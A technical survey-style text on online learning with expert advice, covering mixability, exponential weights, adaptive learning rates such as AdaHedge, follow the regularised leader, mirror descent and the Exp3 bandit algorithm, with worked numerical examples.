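Haussler and colleagues give a formula that yields the constant for many losses with two outcomes. Let ℓ₀(x) and ℓ₁(x) be the losses of prediction x when the outcome is 0 and when it is 1. Under mild conditions, the best bound is c ln K, where c is the upper limit, for x between 0 and 1, of

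(ℓ₀′ℓ₁′² − ℓ₁′ℓ₀′²) / (ℓ₀′ℓ₁″ − ℓ₁′ℓ₀″).

The numerator depends on how steeply the losses change with the prediction, and the denominator on how much they curve. For squared error the ratio is 2x(1 − x), which has a maximum of ½ at x = ½. For log loss it equals 1 everywhere. For the Hellinger loss, where ℓ₀ = 1 − √(1 − x) and ℓ₁ = 1 − √x, it has a maximum of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Haussler and colleagues also show that the bounds for squared error and log loss still hold when outcomes can be any number between 0 and 1. For outcomes between a and b, squared error is mixable with η up to 2/(b − a)², a result that *Prediction of Locally Stationary Data Using Expert Advice* (2023) attributes to Vovk. If temperatures stay within a range of 20 degrees, a learner with ten weather forecasters has a regret of at most about 460 squared degrees, no matter how many days it predicts.

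### Absolute loss

The absolute loss is not mixable for any η. Give two experts equal weight and let one predict 0 and the other 1. Whatever the outcome, one of them loses 0 and the other loses 1, so

g(0) = g(1) = −(1/η) ln((1 + e^(−η))/2).

This number is less than ½ for every positive η. A prediction x loses x if the outcome is 0, and 1 − x if the outcome is 1. These two losses add up to 1, so at least one is ½ or more, and no prediction meets the condition. Haussler's formula gives the same answer, because the absolute loss has no curvature, which makes the denominator zero.

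The Aggregating Algorithm still works in such cases if the learner accepts a weaker condition, with the right-hand side multiplied by some c above 1. Chernov and Zhdanov (2014), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Discounted Loss*, who also extend the algorithm to discounted losses, state the resulting bound as

L ≤ cLₖ + c ln K/η.

If the learner must answer 0 or 1 without randomness, the Aggregating Algorithm becomes the weighted majority vote, and this formula gives the mistake bound of Littlestone and Warmuth. If the learner may predict any number between 0 and 1 and the loss is absolute, c is half as large. With ten experts, the best of which has a total loss of 200, and β = 0.9, the bound falls from 456 to 228, compared with 234 for the randomised vote.

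A multiplier c above 1 allows regret to grow in proportion to the best expert's loss. Lowering η brings c closer to 1 but raises ln K/η, and the η that best balances the two again gives regret of order √(T ln K).

### When a plain average is enough

Many programs predict with the weighted average of the experts' predictions, which is easier than computing a substitution function. This keeps regret constant if the loss is exp-concave. A loss is η-exp-concave if e^(−ηℓ(x,y)) is a concave function of the prediction x for every outcome y. The value of this function at the weighted average prediction is then at least the weighted average of its values at the experts' predictions, which is the mixability condition.

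Every exp-concave loss is therefore mixable, as Kamalaruban, Williamson and Zhang (2015) point out, but the plain average may require a smaller η than the Aggregating Algorithm. For squared error, the second derivative of e^(−η(x−y)²) has the same sign as 2η(x − y)² − 1. With x and y between 0 and 1, it is never positive when η is at most ½. The plain average therefore has a regret bound of 2 ln K, four times the bound for the Aggregating Algorithm.

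| Loss | Method | Regret bound | With K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on [0, 1] | Aggregating Algorithm, η = 2 | ½ ln K | 1.15 |
| Squared error on [0, 1] | Plain average, η = ½ | 2 ln K | 4.61 |
| Hellinger loss | Aggregating Algorithm, η = √2 | 0.71 ln K | 1.63 |
| Log loss | Plain average, η = 1 | ln K | 2.30 |
| Any convex loss between 0 and 1 | Plain average, η tuned to T | √(T ln K/2) | 34 after 1000 rounds, 107 after 10,000 |

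With squared error, the learner's total regret never exceeds 1.15 for ten experts, or 6.9 even for a million.

Unlike mixability, exp-concavity depends on how the predictions are represented. Many classifiers output a raw score for each class and then turn the scores into probabilities. Orabona proves that log loss is still mixable with η = 1 when the predictions are raw scores. But it is not exp-concave in the scores for any η, because exp(−η · loss) is convex where the correct class's score is very low. The learner should therefore convert the experts' scores to probabilities, average the probabilities, and convert the result back to scores.

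The plain average remains in use because it is simple. *Online Evidence-Containment Prediction over Text Spans under Distinct Queries* (Liu and Ding, 2026) applies it to programs that search a document for the passage that answers a question. The learner predicts whether a stretch of text contains the answer before a checker reveals whether it does. Each expert is one labeling of all the candidate stretches that some position of the answer could produce. In a typical document in the paper's data, the candidates have about 90 distinct endpoints, which gives at most 8101 experts. The 2 ln K bound then limits the total extra squared error to about 18.

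### Unequal starting weights and infinite pools

As with Littlestone and Warmuth's infinite list of experts, the learner may start with unequal weights w₁, …, w_K that add up to 1. The bound then becomes

L ≤ Lₖ + ln(1/wₖ)/η.

In the Bayesian reading, the starting weights are the prior.

A pool can be a continuum of experts, such as all straight lines through a set of data. No single expert then has a positive share of the weight, so ln(1/wₖ) is infinite, but a region of similar experts does have a positive share. If experts with a combined share p of the starting weight each lose at most L′, the learner loses at most L′ + ln(1/p)/η. Vovk describes this as competing with a random predictor, which draws one expert according to the starting weights and copies it throughout. The same bound holds if this predictor's total loss is at most L′ with probability p.

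**Linear regression.** Vovk, in *Competitive On-Line Linear Regression*, takes every linear function of n input variables as an expert. In each round the learner sees a vector x of n inputs and predicts a number y. The expert with coefficients w predicts w·x, and the loss is squared error. With a Gaussian prior over w, the learner can keep track of all the experts with one n × n matrix A and one vector b. The matrix starts as a positive multiple a of the identity matrix, and b starts at zero. Each round runs as follows:

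1. When the inputs x arrive, the learner adds the matrix xx′ to A.
2. It predicts b′A⁻¹x.
3. When y arrives, it adds yx to b.

The work per round is on the order of n² operations. If a = 1 and all inputs and outcomes lie between −1 and 1, then for every w

L ≤ L(w) + ‖w‖² + n ln(T + 1),

where L(w) is that expert's total loss and ‖w‖² the sum of its squared coefficients. To compete with all cubic polynomials in one variable, for example, the learner needs four coefficients. After 1000 rounds its extra loss is at most 27.6 plus the sum of the squared coefficients.

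The logarithm of T comes from the size of the region of good experts. Over T rounds, changing a coefficient by about 1/√T adds only a constant to the total loss, so the experts close to the best one hold a share p of the prior on the order of T^(−n/2), and ln(1/p) is about (n/2) ln T. Outcomes between −1 and 1 allow η = ½, and dividing by η doubles this to n ln T. Vovk also proves that no learner can improve on the factor n in front of ln T.

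The method is almost the same as ridge regression, except that it also includes the current x in A when it predicts. This moves the prediction closer to 0 when the inputs are unusually large. Vovk gives an example in which a single input grows very quickly from round to round while y alternates between 1 and −1. Ridge regression, with its predictions cut off at ±1, repeats the previous y and loses 4 a round. The Aggregating Algorithm predicts almost 0 and loses about 1 a round, close to the best expert. The example is extreme, and Vovk does not claim that ridge regression is worse in general.

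Thomas Cover's universal portfolio, which he developed independently, is another special case of the Aggregating Algorithm. Each expert keeps a fixed fraction of its money in each stock and trades every day to restore those fractions. Its loss for the day is minus the logarithm of the factor by which its money grows. With η = 1, an expert's weight is therefore proportional to its wealth. The learner in effect divides its money among all the experts at the start and lets each manage its share, so its wealth always equals the average of theirs.

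Suppose one asset keeps a constant price and the other alternately doubles and halves. Neither gains anything over 100 days. An expert that restores a half-and-half split every day gains 50% on one day and loses 25% on the next, which multiplies its money by about 361 in 100 days if trading is free. A learner that starts by spreading its money evenly over all possible splits multiplies it by about 135, so its regret in log loss is just under 1.

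### A test on bookmakers' odds

The Brier loss extends squared error to more than two outcomes. It adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for the actual outcome and 0 for the others. If a forecaster gives a home win ½, a draw ¼ and an away win ¼, and the home team wins, the loss is ¼ + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/8. Vovk and Zhdanov proved that this loss is mixable with η up to 1, so the Aggregating Algorithm's regret against K experts is at most ln K for any number of possible outcomes. They tested the algorithm on sports results, with bookmakers as the experts.

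The football data cover 8,999 matches in English leagues from the 2005/2006 season to 2008/2009, with odds from eight bookmakers. The tennis data cover 10,087 matches from 2004 to 2007, with odds from four bookmakers. The inverses of a bookmaker's odds add up to more than 1 because the odds include a profit margin. Vovk and Zhdanov therefore raised the inverses to a power, chosen for each match so that the results added up to 1. This reduced each bookmaker's total loss on the football data by 0.7 to 5.8 compared with rescaling the inverses. The bookmakers' total losses differed from each other by similar amounts.

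The table shows the largest amount by which the learner's total loss, at any point in the sequence, exceeded that of the best bookmaker up to then.

| Method | Football, 8 bookmakers | Tennis, 4 bookmakers |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregating Algorithm, η = 1 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| Plain average, η = 1 | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| Plain average, η set by its own guarantee | 1.41 | 2.06 |
| Guarantee of the Aggregating Algorithm, ln K | 2.08 | 1.39 |

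The Aggregating Algorithm's regret was 59% of its worst-case bound on football and 80% on tennis, so the bound was fairly realistic for these data. Replacing the substitution function with a plain average at the same learning rate made almost no difference, although the plain average has no guarantee at that rate. The plain average did worse at the lower rates that do give it a guarantee, 3/16 for football and 1/4 for tennis.

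Merging the forecasts helped. Hedge, which instead picks one bookmaker at random in each round, had regret above ln K on both data sets, whatever its learning rate. It uses only the bookmakers' losses, so it cannot benefit from the curvature of the loss function.

The test shows little about how much a learner can gain from the method in practice, because the bookmakers were so similar. On football, their total losses ranged from 5585.7 to 5596.6, so following the worst bookmaker throughout would have led to a loss only 0.2% higher than following the best.

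Simpler rules were less reliable. Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, report figures from an earlier version of the test, which used 6473 football matches and simple rescaling of the odds. An equal-weight average of the bookmakers had a largest excess of 2.54 on football and 3.79 on tennis, against 1.16 and 1.20 for the Aggregating Algorithm. Bayes' rule, which is optimal for log loss but not for the Brier loss, did best on football (1.06) and worst on tennis (4.65).

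## How should the learning rate be chosen?

The regret bound ln K/η + ηT/8 is smallest at η = √(8 ln K/T). To use this value, the learner must know the horizon T in advance, and the value is tuned for the worst possible data. Later algorithms set η during the game, and some of them have much lower regret when the data are easy.

### What the learning rate means in time

Suppose one expert loses δ less per round than each of the others, which are all equally good. After t rounds, its weight relative to any other expert is exp(ηδt). If K experts start with equal weights, the better one holds about half of the total once this ratio reaches K, which takes

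t = ln K/(ηδ)

rounds. For K = 10, δ = 0.1 and η = 0.136, the best rate for 1000 rounds, this is about 170 rounds. For δ = 0.01 it is about 1700, so the game ends first.

In a long enough game, the learner's total regret from the search hardly depends on δ, because a smaller advantage takes longer to show but adds less regret in each round. The total is about ln K/η, or 17 in this example, which is the first term of the bound.

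A higher η shortens the search but makes the learner more sensitive to luck. If losses are independent coin tosses, two equally good experts typically drift about √(t/2) points apart in t rounds, or 7 points in 100 rounds. A lucky lead of 7 points multiplies an expert's relative weight by 2.6 at η = 0.136 and by more than a thousand at η = 1. It takes roughly ln K/δ² rounds to distinguish a real advantage of δ per round from luck among K experts. The search takes that long when η is about δ, but the learner doesn't know δ.

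Deterministic sequences can also differ in whether a high or low learning rate works better. The table shows the regret of exponential weights with two experts after 1000 rounds. The best rate for 1000 rounds is 0.0745. The second and third sequences come from experiments by de Rooij and colleagues.

| Losses | η = 0.01 | η = 0.0745 | η = 1 | Follow the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same expert wins every round | 70 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
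| The experts take turns and the lead keeps changing | 1.5 | 10 | 123 | 500 |
| One expert wins the first two rounds, then they take turns | 2 | 10 | 75 | 0.5 |

The rate of 0.0745 gives middling results on every sequence. In the third sequence, the expert that leads early stays one or two points ahead, so a very low rate and follow-the-leader both work well, while a rate of 1 makes the learner shift weight back and forth between experts at the wrong times.

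The learning rate does not control how long the learner remembers. If one expert is better by δ per round for 1000 rounds, and another is then better by δ per round, the second needs 1000 rounds to catch up, whatever the value of η.

### When the horizon is unknown

With ten experts, a learner that uses the learning rate that is best for 1000 rounds but plays 100,000 rounds has a regret bound of about 1700. The best rate for 100,000 rounds would have given a bound of 339.

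The doubling trick avoids this by guessing the horizon repeatedly. The learner divides the game into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds, and starts each block with equal weights and the best η for that length. Its total regret is at most the sum of its regrets in the blocks, because the best expert overall does no better in any block than that block's own best expert. Each block's regret bound is proportional to the square root of its length, so the bounds form a geometric series. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) states that their sum is at most 2 + √2, or about 3.41, times the bound for a known T. For ten experts and 1000 rounds, the block bounds add up to 80, compared with 34 when T is known.

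Each restart discards everything the learner has found out about the experts. That can help when the best expert changes, but it is wasteful when the learner is compared with a single fixed expert. In *Adaptive and Self-Confident On-Line Learning Algorithms* (2000), Auer and Gentile replaced the restarts with a smoothly changing rate and obtained a better constant than the doubling trick.

The analysis of a changing rate splits the learner's loss into two parts. De Rooij and colleagues define the mix loss of a round as

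m = −(1/η) ln(p₁e^(−ηℓ₁) + … + p_K e^(−ηℓ_K)),

where pₖ is expert k's share of the weight and ℓₖ its loss. This is the loss that Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm would guarantee if the loss function were mixable. The learner's actual loss h is at least m, and the difference h − m is the mixability gap. By Hoeffding's lemma, the gap is at most η/8 when losses lie between 0 and 1. If the rate never rises, the total mix loss exceeds the best expert's loss by at most ln K divided by the final rate. Adding the two parts gives

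regret ≤ ln K/η_T + (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T)/8,

where ηₜ is the rate in round t. With ηₜ = 2√(ln K/t), each term is at most ½√(T ln K), so regret is at most √(T ln K) after every round T. For ten experts and 1000 rounds this is 48.

The regret bound for the falling rate is therefore √2 times the bound for a known horizon. With many experts, most of this excess is avoidable. *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* cites a strategy that keeps its regret below about √(t ln K/2) at every time t without needing the horizon in advance. The relative error in this approximation vanishes as K grows.

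A program with a falling rate has to apply the current rate to all past losses, so that expert k's weight is exp(−ηₜLₖ). With a constant rate, it can multiply the old weight by exp(−ηℓₖ) after each round. Doing this with a falling rate would leave each loss multiplied by the rate from its own round, so a loss in round 1 would count 32 times as much as an equal loss in round 1000. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* describes this mistake for the bandit version of the algorithm, where it invalidates the usual regret guarantee.

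### Small losses and small variance

Freund and Schapire's bound of √(2B ln K) + ln K requires a limit B on the best expert's loss. A learner that doesn't know such a limit can guess a value and raise the guess whenever the best expert's loss exceeds it.

*How to Better Use Expert Advice* (Yaroshinsky, El-Yaniv and Seiden, 2004) compares such methods for the absolute loss. When the best expert's loss L* is large, all have regret of about C√(L* ln K). Restarting after each failed guess gives C = 3.32. Using a random number drawn at the start to set the sequence of guesses lowers C to 2.49 for the expected regret. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile's smoothly changing rate gives 2.83. The paper's own "weight shift" method brings C close to √2. After a failed guess, it corrects the weights to reflect the experts' past losses instead of resetting them to be equal. With ten experts and L* = 1000,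 the leading term is about 159 for ordinary restarts and 68 for the weight shift.

In *Improved second-order bounds for prediction with expert advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2007) call a bound first-order if it depends on a sum of losses and second-order if it depends on a sum of squared losses. Second-order bounds are less sensitive to a few extreme values. Suppose the best expert loses 1 in each of 999 rounds and 100 in one round. A first-order bound has the total loss times the largest loss under its square root, which is 1099 × 100 = 109,900. A second-order bound has the sum of squares there instead, which is 10,999, so its leading term is about a third as large.

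For exponential weights, they use a different second-order quantity. In each round, the learner computes the variance of the experts' losses, weighted by its own shares. This is small if the experts have similar losses or if one expert holds nearly all the weight. With losses of 0 and 1, for example, the variance is 0.25 when the shares are equal and 0.09 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. Let V be the sum of these variances so far and E a known limit on the difference between any two experts' losses in a round. The learning rate is then

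η = the smaller of 1/E and 1.07√(ln K/V),

and regret is at most 4√(V ln K) + 2E ln K + E/2.

Since V depends on the learner's own weights, a designer can't use this bound to work out in advance how large the regret will be. Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz therefore derive another bound for losses between 0 and 1, with a leading term of 4√(L*(1 − L*/T) ln K). This term is small when the best expert's total loss L* is close to 0 or T, but the bound also has a constant term of 39 ln K. With ten experts, the constant term is about 90, which is more than the entire worst-case bound for 1000 rounds.

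### AdaHedge

The constant rate √(8 ln K/T) balances ln K/η against ηT/8, which is an upper limit on the total mixability gap. The actual gap is often much smaller, and the learner can compute it after every round. AdaHedge, which van Erven, de Rooij and colleagues developed, balances ln K/η against the measured total. If D is the sum of the gaps so far, the next rate is

η = ln K/D.

At the start D is zero, so η is infinite and AdaHedge follows the leader. Suppose two experts have losses of 1 and 0 in each of the first two rounds:

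1. The learner splits its weight equally in round 1 and loses 0.5. At an infinite rate, the mix loss is the change in the best expert's total, which is 0. The gap is therefore 0.5, and the new rate is ln 2/0.5 = 1.39.
2. In round 2, the better expert has a share of 0.8, so the learner loses 0.2. The mix loss is 0.117 and the gap 0.083. The total D is now 0.583, and the rate falls to 1.19.

As the weight concentrates on the better expert, the gaps shrink and the rate nearly stops falling. If the experts keep overtaking each other, the gaps stay large and the rate continues to fall. De Rooij and colleagues prove that regret is at most 2D. They also prove, for losses between 0 and 1,

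regret ≤ 2√(L*(1 − L*/T) ln K) + (16/3) ln K + 2.

For ten experts and 1000 rounds, this bound is 62 in the worst case and 21 if the best expert's total loss is 5. The worst-case bound is weaker than the simple falling rate's bound of 48, mainly because of the constant terms.

AdaHedge also works without knowing the range of the losses. Multiplying every loss by 10 multiplies every gap by 10 and divides the rate by 10, so the weights stay the same. Adding the same number to all experts' losses in a round doesn't change the weights either. The first version of AdaHedge, published by Van Erven and colleagues in 2011, restarted with a lower rate whenever the total gap exceeded a budget. The current version adjusts the rate every round without restarting.

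AdaHedge can lower its rate too far. A few difficult early rounds increase D, which lowers the rate. The lower rate spreads the weight more evenly, and this makes later gaps larger. De Rooij and colleagues observed this in the third sequence of the table above, where AdaHedge's regret keeps growing although follow the leader has a regret of only 0.5.

Their remedy, FlipFlop, alternates between follow the leader and AdaHedge. It follows the leader until the total gap from those rounds exceeds a set multiple of the total from its AdaHedge rounds, then uses AdaHedge until that total exceeds another set multiple of the follow-the-leader total. Its regret is at most 5.64 times that of follow the leader, plus 4.64, so on the third sequence its regret stays below 7.5. It also keeps a worst-case bound of order √(T ln K), with a larger constant. Running Hedge with the two methods as experts would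 not achieve both bounds, because Hedge's own regret of order √T could far exceed the regret of the better method.

Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda (2024), in *Adaptive Learning Rate for Follow-the-Regularized-Leader*, treat the choice of the rate as an online problem of its own. They compare an update rule with the best sequence of rates in hindsight, and prove that their rule is within a constant factor of the best possible ratio. *Adaptive Learning Rates with Surrogate Probability for Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader* (2026) gives the rule in terms of β = 1/η:

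new β = β + z/(βh).

The term ηz accounts for the regret from overreacting in the current round, and h scales the regret from changing the rate. For exponential weights, h can be set to ln K. If z is set to its worst-case value of ⅛, β grows like √(t/(4 ln K)), which gives the falling rate 2√(ln K/t). If ηz is the measured mixability gap, the rule is AdaHedge's update. The two methods differ only in whether they use a worst-case value for each round or a measured one.

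### Random data with a clear winner

The simple falling rate turns out to adapt to some easy data without measuring anything. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, study losses drawn independently in each round from a fixed distribution, where one expert's expected loss is lower than every other's by at least a gap Δ. With ηₜ = 2√(ln K/t) and at least three experts, the learner's expected regret against that expert is at most

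(4 ln K + 25)/Δ,

however long the game lasts.

The proof splits the game at about round ln K/Δ². Before then, another expert can be ahead of the best one by chance, but the worst-case bound limits regret to the order of √(ln K/Δ² × ln K) = ln K/Δ. Afterwards, the best expert's lead is very likely to be at least Δt/2. Multiplying this lead by the learning rate gives an exponent of Δ√(t ln K), so the other experts' shares shrink fast enough that the regret summed over all remaining rounds is finite. Whatever Δ is, the learning rate falls to near Δ at about the time when the data become reliable.

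A constant rate tuned to the horizon lacks this property. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that its regret is of order √(T ln K) even if one expert always has loss 0 and all the others always have loss 1. The regret from searching for the best expert is about ln K/η, which grows as √(T ln K) because η is proportional to √(ln K/T). In a longer game, the learner starts with a lower rate and takes longer to find an obvious winner. The doubling trick has the same problem because the learner has to find the winner again in every block. Mourtada and Gaïffas therefore recommend the falling rate even when the horizon is known.

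In their simulation, ten experts had loss probabilities of 0.3 (one expert), 0.4 (two) and 0.5 (seven). Over 50 trials, the falling rate's regret was small and stopped growing, and it was close to the regret of AdaHedge and follow the leader. The constant rate and the doubling trick did worse. When two experts shared the lowest loss probability, regret grew like √T for every method, but the falling rate and AdaHedge still did better than the other two because they shifted weight away from the eight worse experts sooner.

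No algorithm can improve on the order ln K/Δ, but the constants in the bounds are loose. For ten experts and Δ = 0.1, the upper bound is 342 and Mourtada and Gaïffas's lower bound is 0.09. The worst-case bound of √(T ln K) stays below 342 until about round 51,000, so the new upper bound doesn't improve on it in shorter games. For those games, the evidence for the falling learning rate comes from the simulation.

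The falling rate does poorly when two experts are nearly equal but their difference contains little noise. Suppose two forecasters always agree, except that on one day in a hundred, at random, the second makes an extra mistake. The first is never worse, so a single disagreement shows which is better. But Δ is only 0.01, and the falling rate takes about 19,000 rounds to give the first forecaster ten times the weight of the second. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that on data of this kind the falling rate's regret can be of order √(T ln K), whereas algorithms with suitable second-order bounds have regret of order ln K. Such bounds depend on the squared differences between the learner's losses and the best expert's. *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge* (2026) proves such a bound for an algorithm that has no learning rate.

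### Extreme losses and safe baselines

Adaptive rates can fail when losses have no upper limit. AdaHedge's bound then includes a term proportional to the largest loss observed, and a single huge loss can lower the rate in all later rounds. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (2025) examines losses whose average square is at most θ. For these losses, existing algorithms that adapt to the loss range only guarantee regret of order √(θT ln K) + √(KT). With 1000 experts and θ = 1, the second term is 12 times the first. The paper's algorithms remove the second term by cutting off extreme observations.

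Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, consider losses so variable that even their average square may be infinite. They assume only that the average of |loss|^(1+ε) is at most θ, for some ε between 0 and 1. The best possible regret is then of order

(θT)^(1/(1+ε)) × (ln K)^(ε/(1+ε)).

For ε = 1 this is the familiar √(θT ln K), and for ε = ½ it grows like T^(2/3). The 2025 algorithms do worse than this when ε is below 1. They leave a huge loss out of the weight update, but its square still enters the quantity that sets the learning rate, which makes later learning too slow. Shibukawa and Ito replace the square x² with the smaller of x²/s and |x|, where s is a scale estimated from the data, so a large loss affects the learning rate much less. Their algorithm achieves the best possible order without knowing ε or θ, which is impossible in the bandit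 problem without further assumptions.

A learner may also need to stay close to a trusted baseline, such as a standard medical treatment. Even with low regret against the best expert, Hedge with a falling rate can lose an amount of order √T relative to the baseline. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) combines Hedge at a falling rate with a share of the weight reserved for the baseline. The share starts high and shrinks as evidence accumulates that another expert is better. Regret against the baseline is then of order (log T)², and the worst-case and random-data guarantees still hold, with each bound multiplied by (log T)². The improvement in baseline regret matters only in very long games. After 1000 rounds, (ln T)² is about 48 and √T is about 32, so the orders of the bounds alone show no improvement at that point.

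## What wider family do exponential weights belong to?

Exponential weights are one case of follow the regularised leader, which chooses the weights that minimise past loss plus a penalty. With a different penalty, the same method becomes gradient descent.

### Past loss plus an entropy penalty

Follow the leader fails because the expert with the smallest total loss can change every round. Follow the regularised leader adds a penalty for concentrating the weight. If the experts' totals so far are L₁, …, L_K, it chooses the shares p₁, …, p_K that add up to 1 and minimise

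p₁L₁ + … + p_K L_K + (1/η)(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K).

The last bracket is the negative entropy of the shares. It is lowest, at −ln K, when all shares are equal, and highest, at 0, when one expert has all the weight. At the minimum of the whole sum, moving a little weight from one expert to another leaves the sum unchanged to first order. So Lₖ + (1/η) ln pₖ must be the same for every expert, which makes pₖ proportional to exp(−ηLₖ).

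If three experts have total losses of 1, 2 and 3 and η is 0.5, putting all the weight on the leader gives a sum of 1, and equal weights give −0.20. The exponential weights of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 give −0.36, the lowest possible value.

The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves a regret bound for any penalty by imagining a learner that sees each round's losses before choosing its weights. The imagined learner's regret is at most the range of the penalty, which is ln K/η for entropy. The real learner uses the same weights one round late, so its extra regret depends only on how far the weights move in a round. With exponential weights and losses between 0 and 1, that movement adds at most η/4 to the regret each round. The total regret is therefore at most ln K/η + ηT/4. For ten experts and 1000 rounds, this bound is 48 with the best η, compared with 34 from the direct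 proof.

Random noise can also keep the leader from changing too often. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* analyses a version of Kalai and Vempala's method that subtracts an exponentially distributed random number with mean 1/η from each expert's total loss. A loss of ℓ then displaces the current leader with probability at most ηℓ, and regret is again of order √(T ln K).

### Mirror descent

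Mirror descent reaches the same weights one round at a time. If the current shares are q₁, …, q_K and the new losses are ℓ₁, …, ℓ_K, it chooses the shares that minimise

p₁ℓ₁ + … + p_Kℓ_K + (1/η)(p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + … + p_K ln(p_K/q_K)).

The last bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new shares are from the old ones. The solution multiplies each share by exp(−ηℓₖ) and rescales, as Hedge does. Equivalently, the learner takes the logarithms of its weights, subtracts η times the losses, and exponentiates the results. The logarithm is the "mirror" here, and other penalties use other transformations.

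This view gives another way to prove a regret bound. By an inequality in *Lectures on optimization* (2026), if losses lie between −1 and 1, the learner's regret against expert k in one round is at most η/2 plus 1/η times the decrease in ln(1/pₖ). Since ln(1/pₖ) starts at ln K and can't go below zero, the total regret over T rounds is at most ln K/η + ηT/2.

The proof fails if η decreases during the game. An early rise in ln(1/pₖ) then counts for less than an equal fall later, and because ln(1/pₖ) has no upper limit, the bound becomes vacuous, as Orabona notes. Follow-the-regularised-leader avoids this problem because it applies the current η to all past losses.

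### A quadratic penalty gives gradient descent

Suppose the penalty is instead the squared distance from a starting point x₀, divided by 2η. Without constraints, the sum of past loss and penalty is smallest at x₀ − ηL, where L is the vector of total losses. The learner therefore subtracts η times the new loss vector each round, which for linear losses is the gradient. If the result lies outside the allowed set, the learner moves to the nearest point in the set.

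With total losses of 1, 2 and 3, η = 0.5 and equal starting shares, the quadratic penalty gives shares of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. It can reduce an expert's share to zero, whereas exponential weights always leave every expert a positive share.

For losses between −1 and 1, Orabona gives regret bounds of √(2T ln K) for the entropy penalty and 2G√T for the quadratic one, where G is the largest length of a loss vector. With 1000 experts and 1000 rounds, the entropy bound is 118. If every expert can have a large loss in every round, G is √1000 and the quadratic bound is 2000, which is no better than the trivial bound. But if only one expert has a nonzero loss in each round, G is 1 and the quadratic bound is 63. The better penalty depends on the losses as well as on the set of choices.

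Gradient descent also comes in two versions, which *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* calls lazy and agile. The lazy version keeps the full running total of gradients and moves to the nearest allowed point only when it predicts. For linear losses, this is identical to follow the regularised leader. The agile version starts each update from the last allowed point it used, so it does not retain how far behind an expert has fallen.

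Suppose expert A beats B by one point a round for 1000 rounds, and then B beats A by the same amount. The lazy version takes 1000 more rounds to return to equal shares, while the agile version with η = 0.05 takes 20. With the entropy penalty and a constant rate, both versions give the same weights and take 1000 rounds.

### Gradient descent as exponential weights

Textbooks usually present exponential weights as a special case of mirror descent. *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (van der Hoeven, van Erven and Kotłowski, 2018) goes in the opposite direction and derives gradient descent from exponential weights.

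Every point w on a line, or in a space of d dimensions, is now an expert. The starting weights follow a Gaussian bell curve with mean m and variance σ², and the learner predicts the mean of the current weights. If the loss of w is gw, the update multiplies the density at w by exp(−ηgw). On a line, completing the square gives

exp(−(w − m)²/(2σ²)) × exp(−ηgw) = constant × exp(−(w − m + ησ²g)²/(2σ²)).

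The result is a bell curve of the same width with its mean at m − ησ²g, which is a gradient step of size ησ². For m = 0, σ² = 1, η = 0.1 and g = 3, the prediction moves from 0 to −0.3. The learner only has to store the mean, because it determines all of the infinitely many weights.

When a convex loss is curved, the learner replaces it with its tangent at the prediction. The tangent touches the loss curve there and never lies above it, so the regret measured on the tangents is at least the true regret. If every gradient has length at most G and the best point is within distance D of the start, the regret after T rounds is at most DG√T.

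Koolen (2016) shows what happens when the learner replaces the tangent with a parabola that also lies below the loss:

- **Strongly convex losses** curve upwards at a rate of at least β in every direction. The variance of the weights then shrinks roughly as 1/t, and so do the gradient steps. Regret is of order (G²/β) ln T.
- **Exp-concave losses** may curve only along the gradient. The weights then narrow only in the directions of past gradients, which gives a method called Online Newton Step. Regret is of order (d/β) ln T, where β now measures the curvature of the parabola.

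Koolen had regarded gradient descent and exponential weights as separate, the first based on squared distance and the second on entropy. Van der Hoeven and colleagues prove that every mirror descent method whose penalty meets a regularity condition is exponential weights with some prior, but there is no easy general procedure for finding that prior. In *The Many Faces of Online Learning*, Van der Hoeven (2021) proposes teaching exponential weights as one of the field's central methods.

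The learner can also use this approach to set the learning rate, by treating every pair of a rate η and an expert as a single expert and running exponential weights over the pairs. In one such method, iProd, the loss of a pair is −ln(1 + ηr), where r is the learner's loss minus the expert's. Regret against an expert is then of order √(V(ln K + ln ln T)), where V is the sum of r² over all rounds. The search over rates adds only the ln ln T term, which is about 2.6 after a million rounds.

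### Seeing only the chosen expert's loss

For the bandit problem, the learner can use Exp3, an algorithm by Auer and colleagues that fills in the missing losses with estimates:

1. It draws expert k with probability pₖ and sees its loss ℓₖ.
2. It sets the estimated loss of expert k to ℓₖ/pₖ and every other expert's estimate to 0.
3. It updates all the weights with these estimates, using the exponential weights rule.

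The estimate is right on average because it is ℓₖ/pₖ with probability pₖ and 0 otherwise, so its mean is pₖ × ℓₖ/pₖ = ℓₖ. If an expert has probability 0.2 and loss 0.6, its estimate is 3 one time in five and 0 the rest of the time. Dividing by the probability compensates for how rarely the learner sees that expert's loss.

The price is variance. A rarely chosen expert can have a huge estimate, so a bound that depends on the largest loss is useless here. Orabona proves a sharper one for nonnegative losses, in which regret is at most ln K/η plus η/2 times the sum, over all rounds and experts, of pₖ × loss². With the estimates in place of the losses, the expected value of each term is

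pₖ × pₖ × (ℓₖ/pₖ)² = ℓₖ².

The factors of pₖ cancel. With losses between 0 and 1, the K terms in a round add up to at most K, so expected regret against any fixed expert is at most ln K/η + ηKT/2. The η that minimizes this bound makes it √(2TK ln K).

For ten experts and 1000 rounds, this bound is 215. The same proof gives 68 when the learner sees every loss, so seeing only the chosen expert's loss multiplies the bound by √K. No bandit algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than √(KT), and Exp3's bound is larger than that by a factor of √(ln K). Mirror descent removes this factor by replacing ordinary entropy with Tsallis entropy, which uses powers of the shares instead of logarithms.

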